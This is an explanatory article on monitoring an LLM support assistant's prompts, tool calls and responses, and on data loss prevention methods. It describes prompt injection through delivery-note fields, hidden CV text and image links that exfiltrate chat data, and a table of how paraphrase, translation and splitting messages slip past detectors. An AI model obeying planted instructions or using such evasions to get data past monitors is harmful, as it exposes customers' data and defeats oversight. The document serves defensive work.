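# Monitoring AI Prompts and Responses for Attacks and Data Leaks

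## How an AI application handles text and where it can be inspected

Monitoring AI prompts and responses means reading the text that enters and leaves a generative AI model to catch attacks, harmful answers and sensitive data. These models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A *prompt* is all the text a model receives for one reply: the developer's instructions, the user's request and anything the application has looked up and added. A *response* is what the model produces from the prompt, which may be an answer for a person or a request to run other software.

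Data loss prevention (DLP) is an older practice that overlaps with AI monitoring. DLP tools recognise sensitive data, such as card numbers or patient records, and control where it may go. Most organisations already run them over email, web uploads and files. In an AI application, a monitor also has to look for instructions in the text, because the model may follow them and change what the software does next. How far one kind of tool can replace the other depends a good deal on where each can read the text.

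### One request, step by step

Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer has a support assistant on its website, built on a model rented from an outside provider. The assistant can look up orders in the company's database, get a parcel's location from a courier's API (an interface that lets one program request data from another), and send emails. That makes it an *agent*, a model that can call tools and act over several steps. A signed-in customer asks the assistant where her coffee machine is and asks it to email her the delivery date.

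The application first combines text by several authors into one long prompt for the model. It joins the developer's instructions (stay polite, discuss only this customer's orders) to the customer's question. It also searches the company's help pages and adds two passages on late deliveries, a step developers call retrieval. It adds descriptions of the three tools as well. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts such descriptions into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions.

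The model cannot query the database itself, so it produces a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies the arguments, here the order lookup and the customer's account number. The application runs the query and gets back a *tool result*, in this case a row with her name, address, phone number, the courier's tracking number and a free-text field for delivery notes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, in the Claude documentation, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and the developer's code carries it out.

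The application then sends a second prompt containing the first prompt, the tool call and the row. The model uses the tracking number to produce a call to the courier's API, and the application puts the courier's reply into a third prompt. The model responds with a call to the email tool. After the application reports in a fourth prompt that the email has been sent, the model writes the answer that appears in the chat window. Answering one question has taken four prompts and four responses, and the application has sent the customer's address to the model's host three times.

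Not every application resends the whole conversation. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the application sends only the new tool result and an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI stores the earlier conversation. A monitor that reads that request sees the courier's reply without the question that led to it.

Role labels can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the application return a tool result in a message with the role "user", the same role used for the customer's own words, though a separate type field marks the block as a tool result. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface uses the role "tool" instead. In Anthropic's format, a monitor that sorted text by role alone would classify the courier's words as the customer's.

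Some tool calls never pass through the application. Suppose the retailer replaces the courier's API with a web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The model usually reads the search results before the application receives anything, though Anthropic notes exceptions, such as a search loop that pauses at its limit. Outside those exceptions, the retailer can examine the results afterward but cannot stop the model from reading them.

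*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same path in eight stages. It includes a step that the retailer's assistant skips, in which the application requests a list of available tools from a separate service and adds it to the prompt. If an outside party runs that service, outside text can enter the prompt before any tool has run.

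### Six places to read the text

An *inspection point* is a place on this path where a monitor can read text and act on it. A *detector* is a rule or model that examines the text and returns a verdict or a score. The retailer's assistant has six inspection points.

| Inspection point | What a monitor can read there | What it cannot see from there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's question and anything she pastes with it | Help passages, database rows and courier replies that join the prompt later |
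| Retrieved content | The help-page passages, before they join the prompt | Text that the tools fetch afterwards |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments: the order query, the email's recipient and body | What the tool will return; whether the customer asked for this, unless the monitor also holds the conversation |
| Tool result | The order row and the courier's reply, before the model reads them | What the model will do with them; whether this customer may see the row, unless the monitor knows who has signed in |
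| Response | The answer on its way to the customer | Actions that have already run, including the email |
| Network exit | Traffic leaving the company for the model's host, the courier or a mail server | Searches on the provider's servers; anything the customer's own browser fetches; the content of encrypted traffic, unless the company decrypts it |

Suppliers divide the path differently. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers four inspection points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points apply only to agents and are still in preview. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, which documents the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives retrieved passages their own category and groups tool inputs and outputs in another. Neither list includes the network exit, where DLP tools commonly inspect data.

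NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output checks as the most common type but gives no figures. If that holds generally, many deployments check only the input and output, not the steps between them. In the coffee machine example, those steps include three tool calls and three tool results, which contain the free-text delivery notes and a reply written by another company's software.

The network exit matters because an answer can send data out after leaving the model. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) names eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard, in which he found that an attacker could use an image in the answer to send chat data to an outside server. The reader's software fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the data. If the reader is an employee on the office network, a network monitor may catch the request. The retailer's customer is at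 home, so her browser's traffic doesn't pass through the company's network, and the response check is the last place to catch the image.

Selecting an inspection point in the settings does not guarantee that text is inspected there. Microsoft scans tool calls and tool results only for supported tools, such as Azure Functions, SharePoint and Bing search, and the control has no effect on any others. Controls set on a model can also stop applying when an agent uses that model, because the agent's guardrail (Microsoft's word for a named set of controls) completely replaces the model's. If a team configures the model carefully but gives the agent fewer controls, only the agent's controls apply.

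Each check also adds a small delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds. The coffee-machine request involves one user input, three tool calls, three tool results and one final output, so running all eight checks in sequence would add about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

Another advantage of checking text early is that its author is still identifiable. Once the application has joined everything into one prompt, a detector may have to infer where the developer's instructions end and the customer's words begin. Microsoft advises developers to label system, user and assistant text separately because its controls perform better when they can distinguish the three.

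### Attacks and leaks

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is *direct* when the user types it. For example, a customer might word her message so that the assistant ignores its rule about other people's orders. It is *indirect* when it arrives in other content the model reads. For example, someone might place an order and put instructions for the assistant in the delivery-notes field, which the model reads when a lookup retrieves the order.

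An attacker can plant instructions without opening the chat window. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (which publishes him under that name), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a job applicant hides instructions in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. Both forms of injection work because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Zhang and colleagues list the output of outside services as another source of injected instructions, alongside user input and retrieved documents, so the courier's reply deserves the same suspicion as the delivery notes. An injection can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), so a person reading the text may miss it.

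According to Rehberger, the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and Riley Goodside drew wider attention to it that September by posting examples that worked on GPT-3. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the day after Goodside's post, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He modeled the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

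*Unsafe output* is a response that breaks a content policy or would do harm if software displayed or executed it. For example, the assistant's answer could repeat a fragment of web code from the delivery notes, and the support page could run that code in the customer's browser, even though the words on the screen might look ordinary. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* attributes the fault to the surrounding application, which passed a model's output to another component without checking it enough.

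The two remaining terms describe which way data travels. An *upstream leak* happens when a user or an agent sends sensitive data to an AI service. For example, the customer pastes her full card number into the chat, and the application forwards it to the model's host. A *downstream leak* happens when the AI service returns sensitive data to someone who has no right to see it. For example, the order lookup matches two customers with the same surname, and the answer to one contains the other's address.

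Nobody in those two cases meant any harm. An attack involves intent, but a leak often comes from a careless paste or a badly written query. Microsoft lists models "inadvertently exposing confidential information in responses" among the risks its products address, and that description doesn't mention an attacker. The difference matters for monitoring because a tool that detects one can miss the other. An injection detector would miss the wrong customer's address because nothing in it resembles an instruction. If someone planted an instruction to approve a refund, a DLP rule would let it through because it contains no card number or patient record.

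An attack can cause a leak. For example, an instruction in the delivery notes could make the assistant email other customers' details to a stranger. The attack arrives in the tool result that contains the notes, and the leak occurs in the tool call that sends the email. An assistant can also follow someone without authority when no one has attacked it. A warehouse worker's note to a colleague could, in principle, steer a model that mistook it for an order.

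OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). This ranking is weak evidence of how often either problem occurs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded injection incidents remain relatively few. The low count could mean that attacks are rare or that few organisations can detect them.

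### What a monitor can do with the text

A monitor can allow text, alter it, block it or record it. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a software library, describes checks that can also trigger a retry or hold a tool call until someone approves it. Both are forms of blocking that give the application a way to continue.

Altering text usually means masking sensitive data. The application can replace the customer's card number with a placeholder before sending the prompt to the model's host, and she still gets her answer. NVIDIA's toolkit can mask data in user input and retrieved passages, and can remove it from the response. Altering works better for leaks than for attacks because a card number has a clear beginning and end, while instructions in a delivery note may not. If a monitor removes only some of those instructions, the rest may still do harm.

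The effect of a block depends on where it is applied. NVIDIA's retrieval check can reject a single passage, and the assistant continues with the rest. Microsoft's agents stop altogether. After a blocked tool call, the agent stays idle until the user writes again, while a blocked tool result stops it immediately and keeps the suspect content out of its memory. If the detector was wrong about the courier's reply, the customer gets no answer because of a harmless tracking message. The tool call is still the natural place for a hard stop, because the email has not been sent yet. Microsoft says its security product Defender does this for agents built in Copilot Studio, allowing or blocking each action before it runs.

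Recording leaves the text unchanged and keeps a copy or a note of the verdict. The nearest equivalent in Microsoft's Foundry is "annotate", which attaches the finding to the reply and lets the text pass. This option is available for models, but agents get only annotation combined with a block. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail*, which connects a gateway for model traffic to Microsoft's data-protection service, has a logging-only mode as well as one that checks responses. A team could run a new detector this way for a few weeks and count its mistakes before using it to interrupt customers.

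David C recommends that organisations log enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. He argues that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

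## How conventional data loss prevention recognises sensitive data

To enforce a policy such as "no card numbers in outgoing email", software has to recognise a card number. Recognising a confidential plan that someone has put into their own words is harder. DLP products use about half a dozen methods, most of them older than generative AI, and each fails on different material.

*Data Leakage* (Shabtai, Elovici and Rokach, 2012) counts only accidental releases as leaks, but DLP products also look for theft, so an alert may concern a malicious insider (IT Brew, *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*). *A survey on data leakage prevention systems* (Alneyadi, Sithirasenan and Muthukkumarasamy, 2016) distinguishes DLP from firewalls and intrusion detection because DLP is dedicated to confidential data and analyses both the content and its context, such as the sender and destination. For example,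 a card number may be fine to send to the retailer's payment processor but a leak if sent to a stranger.

### Data stored, moving and in use

DLP tools work in three settings, usually called data at rest, data in motion and data in use (Hauer, *Data Leakage Prevention*).

Data at rest is stored in file shares, mailboxes and databases. A scanner can run overnight and open every attachment. If it finds a spreadsheet of customer addresses in a folder that the whole company can read, the security team can restrict access to the folder. Data in motion is crossing a network, as an email or a web upload, so the tool has to classify the data before the transfer finishes. Data in use is open on someone's device. A program on a laptop can detect an employee copying a file to a USB stick or pasting a customer's details into a browser, before any encryption hides the text from tools that monitor the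 network.

Most early products watched only the points where data left the company's network, according to *Data Leakage Detection/Prevention Solutions*, a survey chapter that draws on a 2008 Forrester report. Products moved onto the device after USB sticks and external drives became common, because a program on a laptop can block copying even when the laptop is offline. Cloud storage has since added more places to watch. Text pasted into an AI assistant starts as data in use and then becomes data in motion, so either a device tool or a network tool might catch it.

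In every setting, the tool must first extract the text that its recognition methods will examine. It unpacks archives and strips out formatting. It needs optical character recognition to read a photograph of a customer list, and it cannot read the contents of an encrypted archive.

### Patterns, checksums and nearby words

Hauer names keyword and regular-expression search among the common strategies. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. One for card numbers might describe sixteen digits, with an optional space or hyphen after every fourth. The tool scans the text for this pattern and reports each match.

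Many other numbers have sixteen digits, possibly including the courier's tracking numbers, so a card rule adds a checksum. This is a calculation that properly formed numbers pass and most others fail. Card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the tool doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten.

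The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment software, passes the Luhn check. Doubling every second digit, starting with the second from the right, turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and bring the total to 30, which passes because it is a multiple of 10. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

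The check is good at catching typing mistakes, since changing any single digit of a valid number makes it fail. Passing the check is weaker evidence that a number belongs to a card. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of ten, so one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes. If an employee emails the courier a list of 5,000 tracking numbers whose digits are effectively random, about 500 will pass. Requiring the leading 4 that Visa numbers have would cut that to about 50, though a rule that also covers other card networks would match more.

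A perfect match shows only that the number is well formed. The test number passes all of these checks, so a developer who pastes it into a bug report may set off an alert even though it isn't linked to any bank account.

To reduce false matches further, a rule can look for supporting words near the match. After a candidate number passes the checksum, the tool searches the surrounding text (say, fifty characters either way) for words such as "card" or "expiry". A team can have the rule block the message if it finds such a word and only record it otherwise. This should avoid blocking most of the tracking numbers, but it will also let some real card numbers through. A customer may answer a question by typing only her card number, with no supporting word, and in a long spreadsheet the heading "Card number" may be hundreds of rows above the number it describes.

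Data loss prevention tools can also match keywords without a pattern. A keyword list might include the code name of an unannounced product, which works well if the name is unusual but badly if it is also an ordinary word. A lot of confidential material has no fixed format or distinctive words. For example, a plan to close a warehouse can consist entirely of everyday vocabulary.

### Exact matching against a database

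A pattern describes what any account number looks like. Exact matching asks whether a particular number belongs to one of the retailer's own customers.

The retailer first exports the columns it wants to protect, such as surnames and account numbers. The tool puts each value into a standard form, removing spaces and changing capitals to lower case, and computes its hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the data. The same input always gives the same code, a slightly different input gives an unrelated one, and nobody can calculate the input from the code. The tool stores the hashes in an index and can discard the originals. In each message, it picks out every value that might be a surname or an account number, standardises and hashes it, and looks for the result in the index.

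Checking for actual account numbers produces far fewer false matches than checking for a pattern. Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers with eight-digit account numbers. There are 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, so a random one matches a customer's about once in 500 times, whereas a pattern for eight digits would match every time. Requiring the surname from the same row as well reduces false matches much further. Surnames alone make a poor index because some, such as Price and May, are also ordinary words.

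The method depends on an up-to-date index and on the value arriving intact. Last night's export won't include a customer who opened her account this morning, and a surname with one wrong letter produces an unrelated hash that matches nothing. The index also needs protecting because, with only 100 million possible account numbers, someone who stole a plain set of hashes could hash every number and identify the real ones. A careful design therefore mixes a secret value into each calculation and stores the secret elsewhere.

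Exact matching detects only data that the retailer has put in the table. If a customer's delivery notes mention that she is in hospital, exact matching misses it because the index has no entry for that remark.

### Fingerprints of documents

Contracts, plans and source code aren't organised in columns, so DLP tools recognise them by what Hauer calls digital fingerprints. The simplest kind is a hash of the whole file, which matches an exact copy under any file name but no longer matches if even one comma is added.

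A more forgiving fingerprint divides the text into small overlapping pieces and hashes each of them. Suppose the retailer's board papers contain the sentence "The retailer will close its Leeds warehouse in March." It has nine words, and cutting it into overlapping pieces of three words gives seven:

1. the retailer will
2. retailer will close
3. will close its
4. close its Leeds
5. its Leeds warehouse
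6. Leeds warehouse in
7. warehouse in March

The tool stores the seven hashes. It cuts each outgoing message into pieces in the same way and counts how many hashes match.

Changing the middle word, "its", to "the" removes the three pieces that contained it. The other four still match, so a rule that asks for four matches would catch the edited sentence. A paraphrase such as "Our Leeds depot shuts this spring" gives away nearly all the same information but matches none of the seven pieces.

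A few corrections to a long document barely reduce the match. A contract of 2,000 words has 1,998 pieces, and changing one word in the middle leaves 1,995 of them intact. With long documents, it matters more whether the tool measures the match as a share of the original document or of the outgoing text. If an employee pastes a 100-word paragraph from the contract into an email, the paragraph supplies 98 matching pieces, which is everything she pasted but only about 5% of the contract. A rule that requires half the document to match would miss the paragraph, while a rule based on the share of the email that matches would catch it, unless she had written several pages of her own around it.

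Fingerprints raise false alarms on shared wording. Two contracts built from the same template have most of their pieces in common even if only one is confidential, so the team has to set the tool to ignore the template. The tool also can't recognise a document that nobody has registered yet, such as a plan that a manager typed this morning.

### Trained classifiers

The methods described so far look for a known pattern or a known item. A trained text classifier estimates what kind of text it is given, so it can flag a document that nobody has registered.

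Building a classifier starts with examples that people have already sorted into two groups, such as confidential and ordinary memos. Software turns each example into numbers. Older classifiers count words, while many newer ones use a small language model to convert each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that separates the two groups. The software converts new text in the same way and uses the rule to give it a score or a category. The team chooses how high a score must be before the tool acts.

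In *PromptShield*, a master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, Keleş (2026) tried this on the kind of text that employees type into AI tools. She trained a classifier on 900 generated prompts from human resources, finance and research, each marked safe, risky or confidential. The classifier combined embeddings with a random forest, a large set of simple decision procedures that vote on the answer. It correctly classified about 73% of 435 prompts that were not in its training data.

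In most of its errors, the classifier confused safe and risky prompts. One borderline case was a request to review salary distribution data for a trend analysis. The request discloses no salary, but it refers to a source that human resources would treat as confidential. Keleş reports that the classifier missed few of the plainly confidential prompts, which is the more important result for a tool meant to stop leaks. The classifier is a small model trained on 900 generated examples, so its results are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform. A larger model would probably do better, but it might still struggle with the salary request, since people could reasonably disagree about the right answer. Keleş partly addresses this by using the employee's role to determine whether to allow a given category of prompt, warn the employee or block it.

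Classifiers also have a broader weakness, because they recognise a subject rather than a particular secret. One trained on restructuring plans might well flag the remark about the Leeds depot, but it might equally flag a newspaper story about another company's warehouse.

### Sensitivity labels

With a sensitivity label, the DLP tool doesn't need to read a file's content. An employee marks the file "Confidential", or software does so after one of the other methods finds sensitive data. The label is normally stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information kept alongside the text. When someone attaches the file to an email, the tool reads the label and applies the matching policy.

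This method is only as accurate as the labels people choose. An employee in a hurry may leave the default label on everything, and a cautious one may mark harmless documents confidential. But where people label well, a label can record a judgement that pattern matching could not make. The chief financial officer knows that the Leeds sentence is secret until March and harmless afterwards, which a detector could not infer from the wording.

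### What survives a change of wording

Each method depends on some feature of the text or its file and stops working when that feature is lost. For example, a Luhn check needs sixteen intact digits in a row, and a fingerprint needs runs of words identical to those in the original. The table is based on these requirements.

| Method | Copied word for word | Lightly edited | Summarised | Translated | Split across messages |
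|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Works | Works while the digits stay intact | Fails unless the summary repeats the number | Works | Fails if the break falls inside the number |
| Keyword near a match | Works if the keyword comes too | Usually works | Often fails | Fails unless the list covers the new language | Fails if keyword and number end up apart |
| Exact match | Works | Works while the values stay intact | Fails unless the summary repeats the values | Works for numbers; spellings of names may change | Fails if the rule needs two values that end up apart |
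| Document fingerprint | Works if the excerpt is long enough | Weakens with each edit | Usually fails | Fails | Weakens, and may miss its threshold |
| Trained classifier | Works as well as on the original | Usually works | Often works | Depends on the languages in its training | Weakens, having less text to go on |
| Sensitivity label | Works for a whole file, not for pasted text | Works inside the same file | Fails in a new file unless software carries the label over | Fails in a new file unless software carries the label over | Fails for pasted parts |

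Splitting text across messages can prevent detection even when no word changes. If an employee sends the first five words of the Leeds sentence in one message and the last four in another, the first message contains three of the seven pieces and the second contains two. The other two pieces spanned the break, so neither message contains them. A rule that needed four matches would catch the whole sentence with one word altered, but it would miss both halves of the unaltered sentence unless the tool added up matches across messages.

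Labels and fingerprints have nearly opposite weaknesses. A label stays on a file even if someone rewrites every line or translates it in place, which can defeat a fingerprint. But if someone copies one paragraph into a chat window, the label is generally lost, while a fingerprint would still recognise the text. Using both covers many cases, but neither helps when someone reads a labelled file and types the gist of it somewhere else. That leaves the classifier, which also tends to flag text about other companies' warehouses.

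Researchers have tried to make matching tolerate rewording while still linking the text to a particular document. In a thesis on detecting reused text, Nawab added variants of word sequences in which a word is dropped or replaced by a synonym. In the Leeds example, the tool would store "will shut its" as well as "will close its". Nawab found that the variants improved detection when the writer had paraphrased the source. They should help least with text like the depot remark, where the word order changes along with the words. Each variant also adds a phrase that an innocent message might contain.

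*A framework for data loss prevention using document semantic signature*, a dissertation at the University of Victoria, proposes a method that relies less on a document's wording. The method summarises a protected document as a set of concepts and compares the concepts in other text with that summary. It gets the concepts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary for one field that records how its terms relate. An ontology could, for example, treat "depot" and "warehouse" as the same sort of place. The dissertation describes the results on two public datasets as very encouraging. An organisation using the method would need a suitable ontology for each field it works in, and a retailer's board papers may cover fields as different as property and staffing.

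Few organisations seem confident that they can recognise sensitive data after someone has modified it. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026), only 9% can do so reliably. The security vendor Netskope, which distributes the report, has an interest in a low figure, but a low figure is also what one would expect if most organisations rely on patterns and fingerprints.

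### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Knowing how a method works is enough to identify which leaks it can miss, but not to estimate how often DLP stops a leak in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) offers some evidence. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Jazz, which sells a DLP product, sponsored the work.

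The survey asked each respondent about their most significant incident. Among those who had experienced data loss, 16% reported that DLP blocked the incident before any data left. In just over a third of incidents, according to IT Brew, DLP caught the problem only afterwards. The remaining incidents, roughly half, could include those that a person or another tool discovered and those in places where no DLP was running. IT Brew quotes the report's conclusion that DLP serves "the vast majority of the time" for detection and later investigation. That overstates these figures, in which about two in three of the incidents that DLP caught were caught late.

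The 16% is a share of respondents who had lost data, according to the Alliance's own page, though IT Brew presents it as a share of reported detections. It doesn't measure the share of real leaks that DLP stops. If a company's DLP stopped fifty leaks last year and missed two, its most significant incident was probably one of the two, because the fifty did no damage. That company would answer this question much as one whose DLP never stopped anything would. A company whose DLP stopped every leak might report no data loss and not be counted at all. Both effects make DLP look worse than it is, but leaks that nobody noticed also go unreported, which makes it look better.

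Sponsorship is another reason for caution. On the Alliance's page, Jazz calls the rule-based framework of DLP "broken" and offers a product that works without rules. In 2016, Alneyadi and colleagues similarly criticised firewalls and other older defences for needing predefined rules, and DLP was then the remedy. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unstructured data surges as enterprises struggle to maintain visibility and security* describes a different survey, in which the security company Thales paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data. If Jazz had a similar role, it could have influenced the results just by choosing to ask about the worst incident instead of all attempted leaks.

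Respondents selected generative AI tools as a data loss risk more often than any other route. Yet only 29% could routinely produce a report covering thirty days of sensitive data sent to these tools. This is probably the survey's most useful number, because it concerns something a respondent can either do or not do. But even a perfectly random sample of 433 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and a random sample of security professionals is hard to get.

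A second survey, published by the security vendor BlackFog in November 2026, supports this. It found that 48% of security leaders could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*. This is compatible with the 29% figure, because providing any record is easier than producing a routine monthly report. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, cited by IT Brew, 32% of people who use AI at work said they had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer's knowledge.

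People who answer surveys can also be wrong about their own networks. Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) reports that the web-filtering company DNSFilter asked IT professionals how many AI tools their employees used, then looked at traffic from its customers. Only 0.5% of respondents said more than ten, but 15.2% of organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors over two business days in August 2026. The comparison is inexact because the respondents and the monitored organisations were different groups, and a connection to a vendor need not mean that an employee was using its tool for work. The middle of the range matched rather well, since 55.3% of respondents said three to five tools and the typical organisation connected to five vendors. The respondents' answers were wrong mainly for organisations with a great many AI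 services, which are presumably the hardest to keep track of.

A survey like the Alliance's can therefore show what security staff worry about and what they believe they can do, but not how many leaks DLP catches. To measure that, someone would have to plant known sensitive items in the traffic and count the alerts. The 29% who can produce a monthly report can include only what their tools recognised. If the retailer's rules look for card numbers and account numbers, its monthly report could include every match and still leave out the fact that someone had told a chatbot about Leeds.

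## Sensitive data in prompts and answers

Employees tend to share sensitive information with a chatbot by pasting a paragraph or typing the gist of it, so a data loss prevention (DLP) tool may have no file to scan. Microsoft warns that pasting or uploading data into an outside AI tool creates a second copy that the organisation can't control and that loses any classification the original had.

The model then rewords what it receives. If an employee asks for a friendlier version of a board paper, a fingerprint that matched her prompt might not match the answer. She may also reveal a secret over several messages. A monitor that reads the whole prompt, including earlier messages, can catch this, but it may repeat the same alert at every turn because those messages stay in the prompt.

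Whether an answer leaks data depends on who receives it as well as what it says. "Her salary is £41,000" is a routine reply to someone in payroll but a downstream leak to a colleague who isn't allowed to see salaries. Pattern matching flags both or neither, so a monitor also needs the user's identity and access rights. Those rights are easier to check before the application retrieves a document than after the model has combined several documents into one sentence.

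### Browser, device, gateway or application

An organisation can check this text in four main places.

| Place | What a monitor can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension or managed browser | Text in the page before encryption, answers on the page, often which account has signed in | Desktop programs, other browsers, personal phones |
| Program on the device | Pasting, file uploads and, where the product supports them, desktop AI tools | Personal devices; often the answer, and which account is in use |
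| Network gateway | Prompts and answers in traffic that it can decrypt | Traffic it can't decrypt, devices on other networks, models running on a laptop |
| Inside the AI application | The whole prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, the answer and the user's identity | Every AI tool that the organisation doesn't run or configure |

Browsers encrypt their traffic to AI services. A gateway that only relays this traffic can record which service an employee contacted and roughly how much data she sent, but it can't read the prompt. To read prompts, the company installs its own certificate on staff laptops, which lets the gateway decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some programs accept only their maker's certificate and refuse the connection, so the company has to exempt or block them. The gateway also ends up inspecting a lot of harmless traffic. *Things to Know About Microsoft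 Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) advises security chiefs to agree positions on privacy with works councils early when they extend network DLP to all websites.

Personal accounts are harder to deal with than unapproved websites because an employee can use the same chatbot, at the same web address, through a work account or her own. Blocking the address would stop both. A browser tool may be able to read which account is signed in, and a gateway may find it in the decrypted request. The check inside the company's own application receives none of the personal conversations.

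This blind spot seems to be large. In the customer traffic that Netskope analysed, 30% of AI users used only personal apps and another 14% used both personal and company-managed ones. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports that personal accounts carry nearly half of workplace AI conversations. Netskope's combined 44% is a share of users, not conversations, so its closeness to Gomez's figure is partly luck. Both figures also come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Gomez writes for Akamai, which has just bought a maker of browser controls.

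Some text never reaches the network. Netskope found that 41% of organisations use Ollama, which runs models on their own machines. A prompt to a model on the same laptop bypasses the gateway, although it doesn't go to an outside AI company either. Agents on laptops are a bigger worry because they can read local files and send them elsewhere. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) recommends treating them as a new route for data to leave. Microsoft has announced DLP for such agents, and most of the features it announced at the same event enter preview in January 2027.

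A company can also encrypt files so that whoever receives a copy can't read it. When a customer asked whether sensitivity labels could stop uploads to ChatGPT or Gemini, Microsoft (2026) pointed to DLP on the device and to labels that encrypt the file. The encryption stays with an uploaded file, but it doesn't protect a paragraph that someone has copied out of the file after opening it.

### Names and similar passages

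Patterns and fingerprints still work on pasted text that keeps its original form. For other text, AI monitors add methods that depend more on context.

*Named entity recognition* labels the words in a text that refer to people, organisations, places and the like. A trained model uses the surrounding words to label each word. In "May rang about her grinder" it should label "May" as a person, and in "the grinder ships in May" as a date. An exact-match index of surnames can't make that distinction. A company can also train the model further on its own documents to recognise internal project names. But many of the names a model recognises aren't confidential. Nearly every business email contains names, so a rule that blocked all of them would make the assistant useless for correspondence.

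Similarity search compares a prompt with the organisation's own documents by meaning. The tool splits each protected document into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (the list of numbers described earlier for classifiers) and stores it. It then converts each prompt in the same way and looks for the nearest stored passage. A common measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the tool multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

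Similarity search could catch the remark that the Leeds depot shuts this spring, because its embedding would probably be close to that of the sentence in the board paper. Unlike a trained classifier, the search also identifies which document the prompt resembles, so the security team can look up who owns that document and who may read it. But the question "Which retailers have closed warehouses in Leeds?" may also be close to the board paper, even though it reveals nothing confidential. Any similarity threshold will miss some paraphrases or block some harmless questions.

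### Masking with later restoration

A masked card number can usually stay masked in the answer, but names often have to be restored. Suppose an employee asks an outside model to draft an apology to Maria Lopez, whose coffee machine was delivered to her neighbour Ana Ruiz by mistake. Before the prompt leaves the company, the tool replaces the names with PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 and keeps a table of the substitutions inside the company. The model writes the letter using these placeholders, and the tool puts the names back before the employee reads it.

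For this to work, each person needs her own placeholder throughout the conversation. If both women became PERSON, the tool couldn't put the right name back in each place. The model also has to copy the placeholders exactly, but it may translate one, drop it or add an ending to it. Some tasks need the hidden value itself. A model can't correct the spelling of a surname or find the depot nearest to an address without receiving them.

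Masking a name can also leave enough detail to identify the person, as in "PERSON_1, our finance director, who joined from a rival in June." If the model writes a tool call that contains a masked email address, the application has to restore the real address before the tool runs, so any check on outgoing data should be run on the restored version. The table that maps placeholders to real values contains all the masked data, so it must be protected as sensitive data.

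### SafeGPT

Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, combine most of these methods in one system for employees who use language models. A prompt passes through three stages:

1. Patterns look for items with a fixed form, such as card numbers and API keys (the passwords that programs use).
2. Entity recognition looks for names of customers and internal projects.
3. Similarity search compares the prompt with a knowledge graph, a network of the company's projects and terms built from its internal documents.

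The system combines the results into a risk level. It blocks a high-risk prompt, asks the user to confirm a medium-risk one, and masks low-risk items before sending the rest. It also checks the model's answer for biased or harmful content and can have the answer rewritten.

In one example, a software engineer pastes an error report that contains a live API key. SafeGPT blocks the prompt and explains why, the engineer substitutes a placeholder, and the model helps with the error. In another, an employee asks for planning advice about an unreleased project. SafeGPT replaces the project's name with a tag meaning "project code", and the plan is still usable. Desai and colleagues don't describe a step for restoring the name. If a tag gave only the type of item, two projects in the same prompt would also look identical.

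The tests used three sets of artificial prompts. One set, PIIBench, imitates disclosures of personal information, and the results imply that it contains 60 unsafe prompts. SafeGPT missed 18 of them, so its detection rate (the share of real leaks it flagged) was 70%. Pattern matching alone missed 20. Neither method flagged a harmless prompt.

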